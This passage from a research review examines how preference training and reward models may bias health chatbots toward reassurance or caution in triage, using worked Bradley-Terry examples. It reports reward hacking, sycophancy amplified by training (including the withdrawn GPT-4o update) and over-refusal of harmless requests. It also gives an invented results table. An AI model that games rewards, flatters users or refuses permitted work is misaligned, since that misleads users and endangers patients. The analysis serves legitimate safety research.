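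Training against a reward model can also produce unprompted reassurance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a support chatbot that began telling users a proposed exercise would not be a burden, though this reassured them about effort rather than danger. The training system added a penalty for the behavior.

Medical benchmarks for reward models do not fill the gap. For *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,026 questions about medical images and had three general practitioners choose the better of two answers to each. The doctors compared the answers on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality, but none of these dimensions measures whether an answer gets the urgency right.

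Language models that act as judges supply many of the comparisons in current preference data, and they may react to an alarmed tone. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked six models, all now old, to compare pairs of answers to maths and science questions, then rewrote one answer in each pair in an emotional tone. The judges changed their verdicts on 20% to 35% of pairs, compared with at most 3% when they judged an unchanged pair twice. They generally marked emotional answers down. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest. This is the most direct evidence of a penalty for alarm, but it may not apply to medical emergencies, because a frightened tone that is out of place in a maths answer may be suitable in one about chest pain.

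AI judges can usually tell how urgent a piece of advice is. In a sample chosen to include difficult cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that their judges' urgency labels agreed well with a clinician's (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Judging whether the advice is good seems much harder. An answer that omits an urgent instruction is seriously incomplete, and in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), AI judges were close to chance at spotting medical answers that clinicians considered incomplete, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.49 to 0.66.

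AI judges can also score more strictly than clinicians without applying the same priorities. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, GPT-5.2 gave one version of a triage tool an average of 4.54 out of 6, while clinicians gave it 5.75. On the other version, the averages were closer, but the judge's scores correlated only weakly with the clinicians'. The strongest correlation was 0.28, for clarity. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such judges, reports that they often confuse surface features with substance. A reward model trained on such a judge's scores could easily pick up a preference for one tone or another.

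### An experiment that separates tone from action

A useful test would vary an answer's tone separately from the action it recommends, because the two don't always match. *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark in which patients put pressure on a model over several turns, describes many unsafe answers that contain warnings but still reassure the user that care can wait.

The researchers would start with pairs of messages that match in length, style and level of worry, and differ only in the facts that decide the case. One message might describe dizziness with weakness down one side, and the other dizziness after a skipped meal. Each message would come with four replies:

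- calm, and says to wait
- calm, and says to go now
- alarmed, and says to wait
- alarmed, and says to go now

All four replies would match in length, layout, amount of hedging and quality of explanation, since reward models or raters respond to each of these. The researchers could use the double rewriting from Bharadwaj and colleagues' study so that no reply stands out as the edited one.

The reward model would score every reply. To measure the effect of tone, the researchers would compare the scores of calm and alarmed replies that recommend the same action. They would then compare "go now" and "wait" replies in the same tone to measure the effect of the action, calculating it separately for emergencies and other cases. The table shows invented results for two reward models.

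| Difference in score | Biased toward calm wording | Biased against escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Calm "wait" minus alarmed "go now", emergency | +1 | +1 |
| Calm "wait" minus alarmed "go now", non-emergency | +3 | +3 |
| Calm minus alarmed, same action | +2 | 0 |
| "Go now" minus "wait", same tone, emergency | +1 | −1 |
| "Go now" minus "wait", same tone, non-emergency | −1 | −3 |

The two reward models would look identical in a test that compared only a calm "wait" with an alarmed "go now", and both would seem to reward missed emergencies. Comparing all four replies shows that the first model scores the right action higher in both kinds of case when the tone is the same. Its highest-scoring reply to an emergency is a calm "go now", so a chatbot trained on its scores could learn to escalate in a calm tone. The second model scores "wait" higher even in emergencies, and changing the wording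 would not fix this. Both models separate emergencies from other cases equally well, because in each the value of "go now" is two points higher for emergencies.

Tone may matter more for one action than the other. Alarmed advice to wait sounds odd, and raters may find a calm instruction to call an ambulance either reassuring or unconvincing. The researchers should therefore report the effect of tone for each action before averaging the two.

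To find the reward model's escalation threshold, the test would need messages with a range of emergency probabilities, say 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and not only clear-cut cases. The threshold implied by the scores would be the probability above which "go now" scores higher than "wait". The researchers could compare it with the threshold that their chosen cost ratio requires.

Such a test would need several clinicians to label the messages without seeing the replies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), which analyses physicians' grades of AI answers to health questions, the physicians disagreed on 25.8% of the judgements about emergency referrals. The test would also need several reward models, since Christian and colleagues found large differences even between models from the same developer. The models' raw scores have very different ranges, so the researchers would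 have to divide each difference in score by the spread of that model's scores.

Finally, human raters should compare the same replies. If they favoured calm wording as much as the reward model did, the bias would come from the ratings; otherwise, it would have arisen in training. With 100 messages, the margin of error on a share near 50% would be about ten percentage points, so detecting a subtle bias would take several hundred messages.

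### Repairs and their limits

If a reward model favoured calm wording, a developer could add training pairs that teach it not to. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this for their five features. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the originally chosen answer as the preferred one. After further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, the average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

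Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 23 and 17 percentage points. The improvement for length was too small to distinguish from chance. Disagreement rose by about four or five points for list formatting and agreement with the user, which could also be chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

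The same recipe could easily overcorrect for tone. If the calm answer loses in every new pair, the reward model may learn that calm answers are bad and start to reward alarm. A safer set would use all four kinds of reply, and the reply with the right action would win whatever its tone. Calm and alarmed answers would then win equally often, and only the advice would predict the winner.

*DynaCF* (2026) describes a way to find the training pairs that most need attention. The method rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise features such as tone and formatting, then measures how much the answer's scoring lead over the rejected one changes. The rewrite must preserve the meaning, which is harder in triage than in most settings. For example, changing "call an ambulance now" to "consider calling an ambulance" softens the tone but also changes the advice.

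Developers can also edit a reward model's internal activations without retraining it. Fein and colleagues gave each reward model pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as hedging, and averaged the activations for each version. The difference between the averages gives a direction p (scaled to length one) that represents the feature. For each new answer with activations h, they removed the part that lies along that direction before calculating the score:

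edited h = h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets the strength of the edit and a value of 1 removes that part completely.

This reduced the biases about length and hedging, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within a point of its original 70.1%. The edited reward models tended to favour hedged answers on questions they would otherwise have got wrong and direct answers on questions they would have got right. The best strength for the edit varied between models. At full strength, it raised the correlation between favoured confidence statements and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies a different edit to features such as length, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, but not to calmness.

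Fein and colleagues could not edit the reward models to give lower scores for agreeing with users' wrong suggestions without also lowering the scores for agreeing with correct ones or causing other problems. A preference for calm replies might be similarly hard to remove. If a reward model represents "this sounds calm" and "nothing is seriously wrong" along much the same direction, removing the first would damage its ability to distinguish cases where waiting is safe. The experiment with four replies could detect this damage, because the edit would shrink the difference between the value of "go now" in emergencies and its value in other cases.

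A fix that works on a reward model can still cause problems when a language model is trained against it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model adjusted to penalise long answers. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

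Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence are linked. Hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty discourages it, and a reward model that already scores confident answers higher discourages it further. In triage, a penalty on long answers might lead a model to drop the sentence about when to call an ambulance, and a penalty on calm wording might lead to more alarming advice for everyone. Neither effect has been shown, since the experiment used general prompts and factual questions.

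Tests of the reward model alone cannot rule out such shifts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome also depends on which language model the developer trains and what answers it tends to write. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to certify success, though this does not mean that all 30 failed. Twelve reported better results from the trained model but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new bias.

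They recommend using the repaired reward model to train at least two language models, or to select among their answers, and then checking length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as the feature the repair was meant to fix. A developer of a health chatbot would also need to check for missed emergencies and false alarms.

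## How pairwise training changes the point at which a model escalates

Raters' votes do not record how much harm each error does, so a chatbot can learn to miss emergencies even if its raters do not prefer calm answers and its reward model reproduces their votes exactly.

### Unbiased votes can favour waiting

Suppose 100 people send indistinguishable messages, 10 of them have an emergency, and R = 20. As in the earlier hindsight example, the raters know how each case ended and pick the answer that was right for that person. They choose "wait" 90 times and "go to hospital now" 10 times, so the Bradley-Terry score for "wait" is higher by ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points. But telling all 100 people to wait causes 200 units of harm, while sending them all to hospital causes 90.

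Under pairwise training, "Go now" scores higher only when more than half of similar cases are emergencies, so the threshold for escalating is 50%. Weighing the harm of a missed emergency against that of a false alarm gives a threshold of 1/21, or about 5%.

| Chance of an emergency | Score lead of "go now" | Harm avoided per person by escalating, R = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.9 | −0.6 |
| 10% | −2.2 | +1.1 |
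| 30% | −0.8 | +5.3 |
| 50% | 0 | +9.5 |
| 70% | +0.8 | +13.7 |

When the risk is between 5% and 50%, waiting scores higher than escalating, although escalating would do less harm. The scores still rise with the risk, so the model recognises risk and only its threshold for escalating is wrong. A developer who has chosen a value of R could correct the threshold by giving some votes more weight.

The problem arises only when the messages leave doubt about which cases are emergencies. If all 10 emergencies mentioned weakness down one side, the reward model could learn to score "go now" higher for those messages and "wait" higher for the rest. The problem also depends on how the raters vote. Raters who didn't know the outcomes but weighed the two errors at R = 20 would choose "go now" all 100 times, and their votes would set the right threshold. If they chose the answer more likely to be right,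 they would choose "wait" all 100 times. The rating instructions could therefore matter as much as the raters' medical skill.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the votes but that the reward model cannot see, such as who the rater was or, in the example above, how the case ended. When votes from different hidden contexts are mixed, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by how often each one beats the others on average, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This ranking can differ from a ranking by expected utility, which is the average benefit of each answer.

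Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which are American aid for low-income students. Training on these users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, while the few who need the money lose a great deal. People with an emergency are likewise a minority who lose a great deal when training follows what most users prefer.

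The two rankings agree if every answer's benefit varies around its average in the same way and that variation has a reasonably ordinary shape. Triage breaks the first condition, because in the 100 cases waiting does either 0 or 20 units of harm, while escalating does either 0 or 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that playing down extreme values is not always a fault, because a method that followed the strongest preferences could serve a small group with dangerous preferences.

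With more than two answers, ranking by average win rate can also favour a compromise. For example, out of 100 indistinguishable patients, 60 might need no care, 30 a doctor within days and 10 an ambulance. Raters who know the outcomes compare every pair of answers, and for the 30 who need a doctor, they prefer hospital to staying at home. "Stay at home" wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. "See a doctor this week" wins only 40% against staying at home but 90% against hospital, so its average of 65% is the highest. ChatGPT Health's advice also skewed toward the middle of its scale, but there is no evidence that ranking by average win rate was the reason.

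### What the votes leave out

More votes of the same kind would not help. Raters who know the outcomes would split 90 to 10 whatever the value of R, yet escalating is better than waiting only when R is above 9. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by expected utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a similar result for the choice between whole models. In its example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, and another improves the style of its answers to two questions. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the medical correction is worth 100 units and each style improvement only 0.2. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the size of an improvement from how consistently people choose it. Nearly everyone would choose an answer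 without a spelling mistake over one with it, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would rate both improvements as about the same size.

Whitfill and Slocum also asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements on general conversations. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. Some of that advantage is expected because only the first model had seen any amounts. Still, the result suggests that people can report how much an improvement matters, and that their choices alone do not convey this well.

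Hesitant votes can carry some of the missing information. Suppose raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with each unit of harm worth 0.1 points. They would choose "wait" in 52.5% of the harmless cases, where little is at stake, and "go now" in 88% of the emergencies. "Go now" would then narrowly win, with 51.6% of the votes across all 100 cases. If each unit were worth a full point, raters would be more decisive, choosing "wait" in 73% of the harmless cases, and the share of votes for "go now" would fall to 34%.

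Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this effect among people with different preferences. They compare the best average benefit a model could provide with the benefit it provides after training on votes. In the worst case, the ratio of the first to the second grows as the votes become more decisive, and it can grow exponentially under standard preference training with a limit on how far the model may move. The worst case is weak evidence about the typical loss, but decisive raters are not necessarily better for training.

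### Adding a taste for calm answers

Now suppose the raters prefer calm answers. When the chance of an emergency is 50%, they choose the calm "wait" 70% of the time instead of 50%. If this preference shifts the log-odds of every vote toward "wait" by the same amount, ln(7/3) or about 0.85, then "go now" wins a majority only when the chance of an emergency is above 70%. That threshold would be right if a missed emergency were only 3/7 as bad as a false alarm.

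A preference for urgent advice among raters would lower the threshold, but a mild preference would not lower it enough. If raters chose "go now" 70% of the time when an emergency was as likely as not, the threshold would be 30%. To lower it to 1/21, they would have to choose "go now" in 20 out of 21 such cases. Raters told to look for harm might come close to that rate, or exceed it and train the model to raise too many false alarms.

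Averaging over many raters cancels out their individual preferences only if those preferences vary randomly between raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, and that this shift would survive averaging and enter the reward model's scores. They propose ways to test this, but nobody has measured how large the effect is in real preference data, or whether it favours calm or urgent answers.

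### How training amplifies a preference

The reward model's scores then act on a language model that already has habits of its own. For two answers, the exact solution given by Rafailov and colleagues can be written as

log-odds of escalating after training = log-odds before training + (score of "go now" − score of "wait") / β.

Suppose the starting model escalates a certain kind of message 60% of the time, and raters prefer waiting by 70 to 30. The starting log-odds are 0.41 and the score difference is −0.85. At β = 1, the log-odds fall to −0.44 and the model escalates 39% of the time. At β = 0.1, the score difference counts ten times as much, so the log-odds fall to −8.1. The model then escalates about 0.03% of the time, or roughly one message in 3,200, even though 30% of raters preferred escalating. A model that escalated 95% of the time before training would escalate only 0.4% of the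 time afterwards.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe preference collapse, the extreme case in which a trained model almost ignores minority preferences. They show that this can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With two answers and a penalty weight of β = 1, the trained model matches the raters' split only if it gave both answers equal probability before this training. They propose a different penalty that makes the model match the split, and it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% on two small models.

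Matching the split would not solve the problem in triage. If the 100 indistinguishable patients wrote to a chatbot that escalated 30% of the time at random, it would miss about seven of the 10 emergencies and raise 27 false alarms. At R = 20, that amounts to 167 units of harm, far more than the 90 from sending everyone to hospital.

The same formula also shows what happens to the threshold, taken here as the chance of an emergency at which the model is equally likely to escalate or not. Assume that the starting model's log-odds of escalating rise one for one with the log-odds of an emergency, as the reward model's score difference does in these examples. Setting the trained model's log-odds to zero then gives

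log-odds of new threshold = (β × log-odds of old threshold + log-odds of reward model's threshold) / (β + 1).

The new threshold lies between the old one and the reward model's, and a smaller β brings it closer to the reward model's. The table starts with a model whose threshold is exactly right for R = 20.

| β | Threshold after unbiased votes | Threshold after votes with a taste for calm |
|---|---|---|
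| Before training | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 18% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 62% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 70% |

Training on unbiased votes at β = 1 is enough to cut this model's implied cost ratio from 20 to about 4.5. If a model started out so reassuring that its threshold was 90%, the same training would instead lower the threshold to 75%, and the model would miss fewer emergencies.

These calculations allow only two answers per message, while a real model chooses among countless wordings with different scores. They also assume that the reward model fits the votes exactly, that training reaches the exact solution, and that the model can adjust its answer to one message without affecting any other. Developers often stop training earlier, which Xiao and colleagues expect to reduce the distortion but not remove it. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying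 every score by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. The 0.03% therefore indicates how strongly training can amplify a preference, but it is not a forecast for a real chatbot.

### Predicting which behaviour will grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the restriction to two answers. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main theorem covers any behaviour that can be measured in an answer. If r is an answer's score, then training to the exact solution changes the average level of the behaviour by

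covariance(behaviour, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β),

where both terms are calculated over the answers that the starting model would give. The behaviour becomes more common if it tends to appear in the answers with high values of e^(r/β).

For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait, the change equals

q(1 − q) × (average of e^(r/β) with the behaviour − average without it) / overall average,

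where q is how often the starting model shows the behaviour. If q is 0 or 1, nothing changes, because training has no alternative answers to make more common. When training is light (a large β), the direction depends only on the average scores. Light training would therefore increase missed emergencies if, among the starting model's replies to people with emergencies, the ones that say "wait" scored higher on average than the ones that say "go now". A developer could check this before training a chatbot.

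Heavier training, meaning a smaller β, can reverse the direction of the shift, because e^(r/β) then gives enormous weight to a few answers with very high scores. Suppose every "wait" reply to an emergency scores 1, while 19 in 20 "go now" replies are clumsy and score 0, and the other one is excellent and scores 10. The "wait" replies have the higher average score, 1 against 0.5. At β = 10, their average weight is also slightly higher, 1.11 against 1.09, so missed emergencies become a little more common. At β = 1, the average weights are 2.7 for "wait" and about 1,100 for "go now", so the trained model nearly always gives the excellent urgent reply. Rare high-scoring "wait" replies could cause the opposite reversal.

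Shapira and colleagues then relate the scores to the votes. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average score whenever their average log-odds of winning are positive, which winning most of the votes does not guarantee. In triage, suppose raters choose a calm "wait" over "go now" 75% of the time, except that one in five "wait" replies is obviously dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. The "wait" replies still win 60% of all comparisons, but a 1% win rate corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, which brings their average score just below that of the urgent replies. Light training would then slightly reduce missed emergencies. Real votes rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a poor fit gives the wrong direction.

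The experiments used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does. For each question, a language model was told to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Three open reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

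They then let another language model write several answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common where correction had scored higher. The same language model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. This is good evidence that average scores predict the direction of the change, at least when choosing among a model's own answers. The evidence about agreement itself is weaker, because the two sets of instructions may have produced answers that differed in style as well as opinion, and the researchers did not match the answers for length or tone.

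They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep training from increasing it, but did not test it. If agreeing answers have a larger average weight than other answers, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the larger average divided by the smaller. Otherwise, it is zero. A developer could apply the same penalty to "wait" replies to emergencies, but would first need to know which messages describe an emergency. The penalty would also preserve the starting model's record without improving it, even if that record was poor.

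### When comparisons raise false alarms

Pairwise training can also make a model too cautious. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in an experiment with a simulated robot. The robot arm pushes a small cube past an object it must protect. A small language model reads a description of the planned push and gives a probability to each of 12 outcomes, nine of which are hazards. If the hazards' total probability is above a threshold, the robot does not push.

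The researchers calculated the true probabilities by simulating each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. Before the comparisons began, the model's hazard probabilities were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average on new layouts. The researchers then gave it feedback from a truthful judge, a fixed rule that picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened. They applied the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the model's probabilities.

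Pairwise training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulations of that push. With the threshold still at 23%, the share of pushes that the model wrongly rejected, the equivalent of false alarms, rose from 1.7% to about 13%. The share it wrongly allowed, the equivalent of missed emergencies, fell from 3.7% to zero.

In a pairwise comparison, the outcome closer to the truth wins, so an outcome that never happens can still win. Suppose 90% of dizzy patients recover at home, 10% have a stroke, and none have anything in between. A judge compares every pair among "recovers", "needs a doctor this week" and "stroke". The middle outcome beats "recovers" when a patient has a stroke, and beats "stroke" when a patient recovers. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives about 81% to recovery, 16% to the middle outcome and 3% to stroke. The true risk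 of an emergency is 10%, but the estimate is 19% if the developer counts the middle outcome as an emergency and 3% if not. If the judge compared only recovery and stroke, the fit would be correct, because each would win as often as it happened.

Training on more comparisons did not remove the error in the robot experiment, because it brought the model closer to the solution of the training problem. Shi and colleagues had calculated in advance that this solution would put about 38 points on outcomes that never occurred.

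The extra false alarms depended heavily on which outcomes counted as hazards. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that drops below the table top but ends up on the table, and all four counted as hazards. When the researchers removed them and retrained the model, it still put far too much probability on outcomes that never occurred. But the average loss from worse decisions under the old threshold fell from 3.2 points of utility per decision to 0.6, which was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

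Raising the threshold to between 42% and 46% also recovered the loss, so most of the damage was to the model's calibration, not its ranking of pushes by risk. Choosing that threshold required true outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. The model also remained worse at picking the best of several pushes. But when the penalty for a hazard was nine times the reward for a success, the model's overestimates of risk happened to act as a safety margin, and with the main amount of training data it did better than a model trained by a more accurate method.

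The more accurate method used the same comparisons but took the judge's rule into account. For each comparison, its loss was

−log(total probability of all outcomes that would have led the judge to give this verdict).

The correct probabilities minimise this loss on average, and in the main experiment the model put less than one point on outcomes that never occurred. The comparisons therefore contained enough information, and the error came from how the Bradley-Terry loss used them. But the method requires the judge's exact rule, which human raters cannot supply, so Shi and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic tool, not a remedy developers could use.

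The experiment covers one task, one small model and one judge. Unlike in ordinary preference training, the judge compared outcomes instead of advice, and the training included no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shi and colleagues did not test whether such feedback can make a model underestimate hazards, though the stroke example shows that it could.

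## Models compared before and after post-training

Preference training could, in theory, raise or lower a chatbot's threshold for escalation. Testing one model on the same emergencies before and after this training would show its effect directly, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Existing before-and-after comparisons instead use exam questions, moral dilemmas, investments and business decisions. Some results point toward reassurance or inaction and others toward caution. Most of these studies also compare models that differ by several kinds of training, so they cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

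### Emergency advice after other kinds of training

Two medical studies follow one model through training, but in both, the training explicitly rewards urgency. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to do telephone triage for eye problems, with language models playing the callers. The training data came from 70 triage rules and included no human ratings. The model correctly classified 4 of 42 emergencies before training and 29 of 42 after. Its overall agreement with the guidelines rose from 61.7% to 74.1%, so it had not simply begun to treat every call as an emergency.

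*MamaReason* (2026) describes a clinical model trained first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning reward includes separate scores for diagnosis, critical findings, urgency and management, whereas general preference data have no separate score for urgency. These studies show that post-training can greatly change how a model handles emergencies, but they don't show what happens when raters just choose the answer they like better.

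### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what happens when a model learns a friendlier style. They took 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies more warmly without changing their content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. This is supervised fine-tuning, the technique behind instruction tuning, rather than preference training, because the models never learned from a choice between two answers.

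The warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 7.4 points higher on average over four tests. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests. The overall gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 12.1 points when the user expressed an emotion and stated a wrong belief. Remarks about how much was at stake made almost no difference.

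Fine-tuning alone does not explain these errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, whose knowledge score fell. Warm training therefore seems to have made most of the models answer less reliably in conversation without reducing their knowledge.

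The implications for emergencies are less clear, because a wrong answer to an exam question can make a condition seem more or less serious, and MedQA does not record which. In one worrying example on the web page for *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a warm model goes along with the myth that coughing helps during a heart attack. The researchers put reassurance into the training data themselves by asking for "sincere reassurance and encouragement" in their instructions for rewriting the replies, which are printed in a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They suggest that human raters may also reward warmth over correctness, but they did not test this.

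### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained an update to GPT-4o, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

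Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4 points. The frank answer still leads after any two changes, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points after all three. A developer who tested each change separately would not have seen the flattering answer win.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Health advice has the same problem when users rate an answer before they know whether they were ill.

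This is useful evidence that user ratings can help push a released chatbot toward pleasing people. It does not isolate their effect, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. A chatbot that pleases people can also alarm them. According to OpenAI, the model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions as well as flattering them. OpenAI tests answers about health and suicide before its releases, but its account does not include the results for this update.

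### A bias toward doing nothing

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that chatbots responding to moral dilemmas showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a preference for letting harm happen over causing it by acting. Unlike people, most of the chatbots also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question.

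To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the version tuned for chat had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the pretrained version or in Centaur, a version trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Chatbot training therefore seems a likely source, but it includes both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

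The omission bias would make chatbots tell too many people to wait if it carried over to triage. It may not carry over, because in a moral dilemma the person who acts is usually responsible for harming somebody, whereas calling an ambulance for a stroke harms nobody. The lean toward "no" could cause either missed emergencies or false alarms, depending on how the question is worded. A chatbot with this bias might answer no to both "Should I go to hospital?" and "Is it safe to stay at home?" when asked about the same symptoms.

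### Evidence of a pull toward caution

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, found that a small amount of training made a model avoid risk. They fine-tuned separate versions of Mistral 7B on harmless, helpful and honest answers, using about 60 examples for each, and another version on all 180. They asked each version many times whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse as an investor. The original model mostly chose risk-neutral, while the version trained on all three sets chose risk-averse 98% of the time. That version also invested less of an imaginary sum, and telling it to love risk did not easily undo the change.

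Some of this caution would not reduce an investor's average return. One question offered an even chance of doubling the money invested or losing it all, which on average is no better than keeping the money. The results were more concerning on a task based on real companies, in which the models scored companies' investment plans from transcripts of their earnings calls. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the version with all three kinds of training, and that version's scores no longer reliably predicted how much the companies went on to invest. The model may have become extremely cautious, or training on so few examples may have damaged its ability to do the task.

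Investment tasks cannot show whether a model has learned to avoid bold actions or bad outcomes, because an investor can avoid both by keeping the money and doing nothing. For a patient with chest pain, doing nothing is the risky choice. A model that had learned to avoid bold actions might tell the patient to wait, while one that had learned to avoid bad outcomes might send them to hospital.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) includes cases in which the cautious choice requires action. In one, tests at a food factory find contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep monitoring it or halt production. This is fairly similar to the choice between waiting and going to hospital. Park gave 20 such business decisions to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its post-training, 50 times each. The model favoured the option that put safety, honesty or other people's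 interests first in 10 of the 20 decisions before post-training and in 19 after it.

The pretrained model's 10 decisions may not reflect any real priorities. In those decisions, it chose the favoured option only 58% of the time on average, which is close to chance. Pretrained models have not learned to follow instructions, and this one sometimes gave answers that Park could not use. Part of the change from 10 to 19 could therefore come from the model learning to answer the question at all. The post-trained model had a much clearer preference, choosing this option 92% of the time on average in the decisions where it favoured it.

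Park also added pressure toward the other option, for example by saying that the company was close to bankruptcy. This reversed the pretrained model's majority choice in 20 of 30 cases and the post-trained model's in 5 of 57. Park concludes that post-training makes a model less able to change its recommendation. But pressure lowered the average share of safe choices from 58% to 43% in the pretrained model and from 92% to 82% in the post-trained one. By a rough calculation, these are drops of about 0.6 and 0.9 in log-odds, so the post-trained model seems to have responded at least as strongly. A simpler explanation for its fewer reversals may be that it started much further from the point where its majority choice would flip. A triage model with a lower escalation threshold would behave in the same way.

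### Refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program has mistaken a harmless request for a dangerous one. Researchers call this over-refusal and often treat it as a sign that safety training has gone too far. It is weaker evidence about triage, because refusing to answer is different from telling someone to get urgent care. "I can't give medical advice" doesn't warn someone who is having a stroke, and adding "please see a doctor" still doesn't tell them to hurry. A chatbot that is too cautious about answering can therefore miss emergencies.

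In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions that the accompanying images could not answer, so refusing was correct. They compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and two related preference methods, ORPO and SimPO. Post-training raised refusals more than written instructions did, but it also produced replies that refused and then tried to answer anyway. Suresh and colleagues warn that a high refusal rate does not show that a model has detected the missing evidence, because it may only have become more likely to refuse in general. A triage study would likewise need to distinguish recognising emergencies from escalating more readily.

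### Which stage of training makes the difference

A few developers publish checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does this for its OLMo and Tulu models, and researchers have used these checkpoints to find when a behaviour appears.

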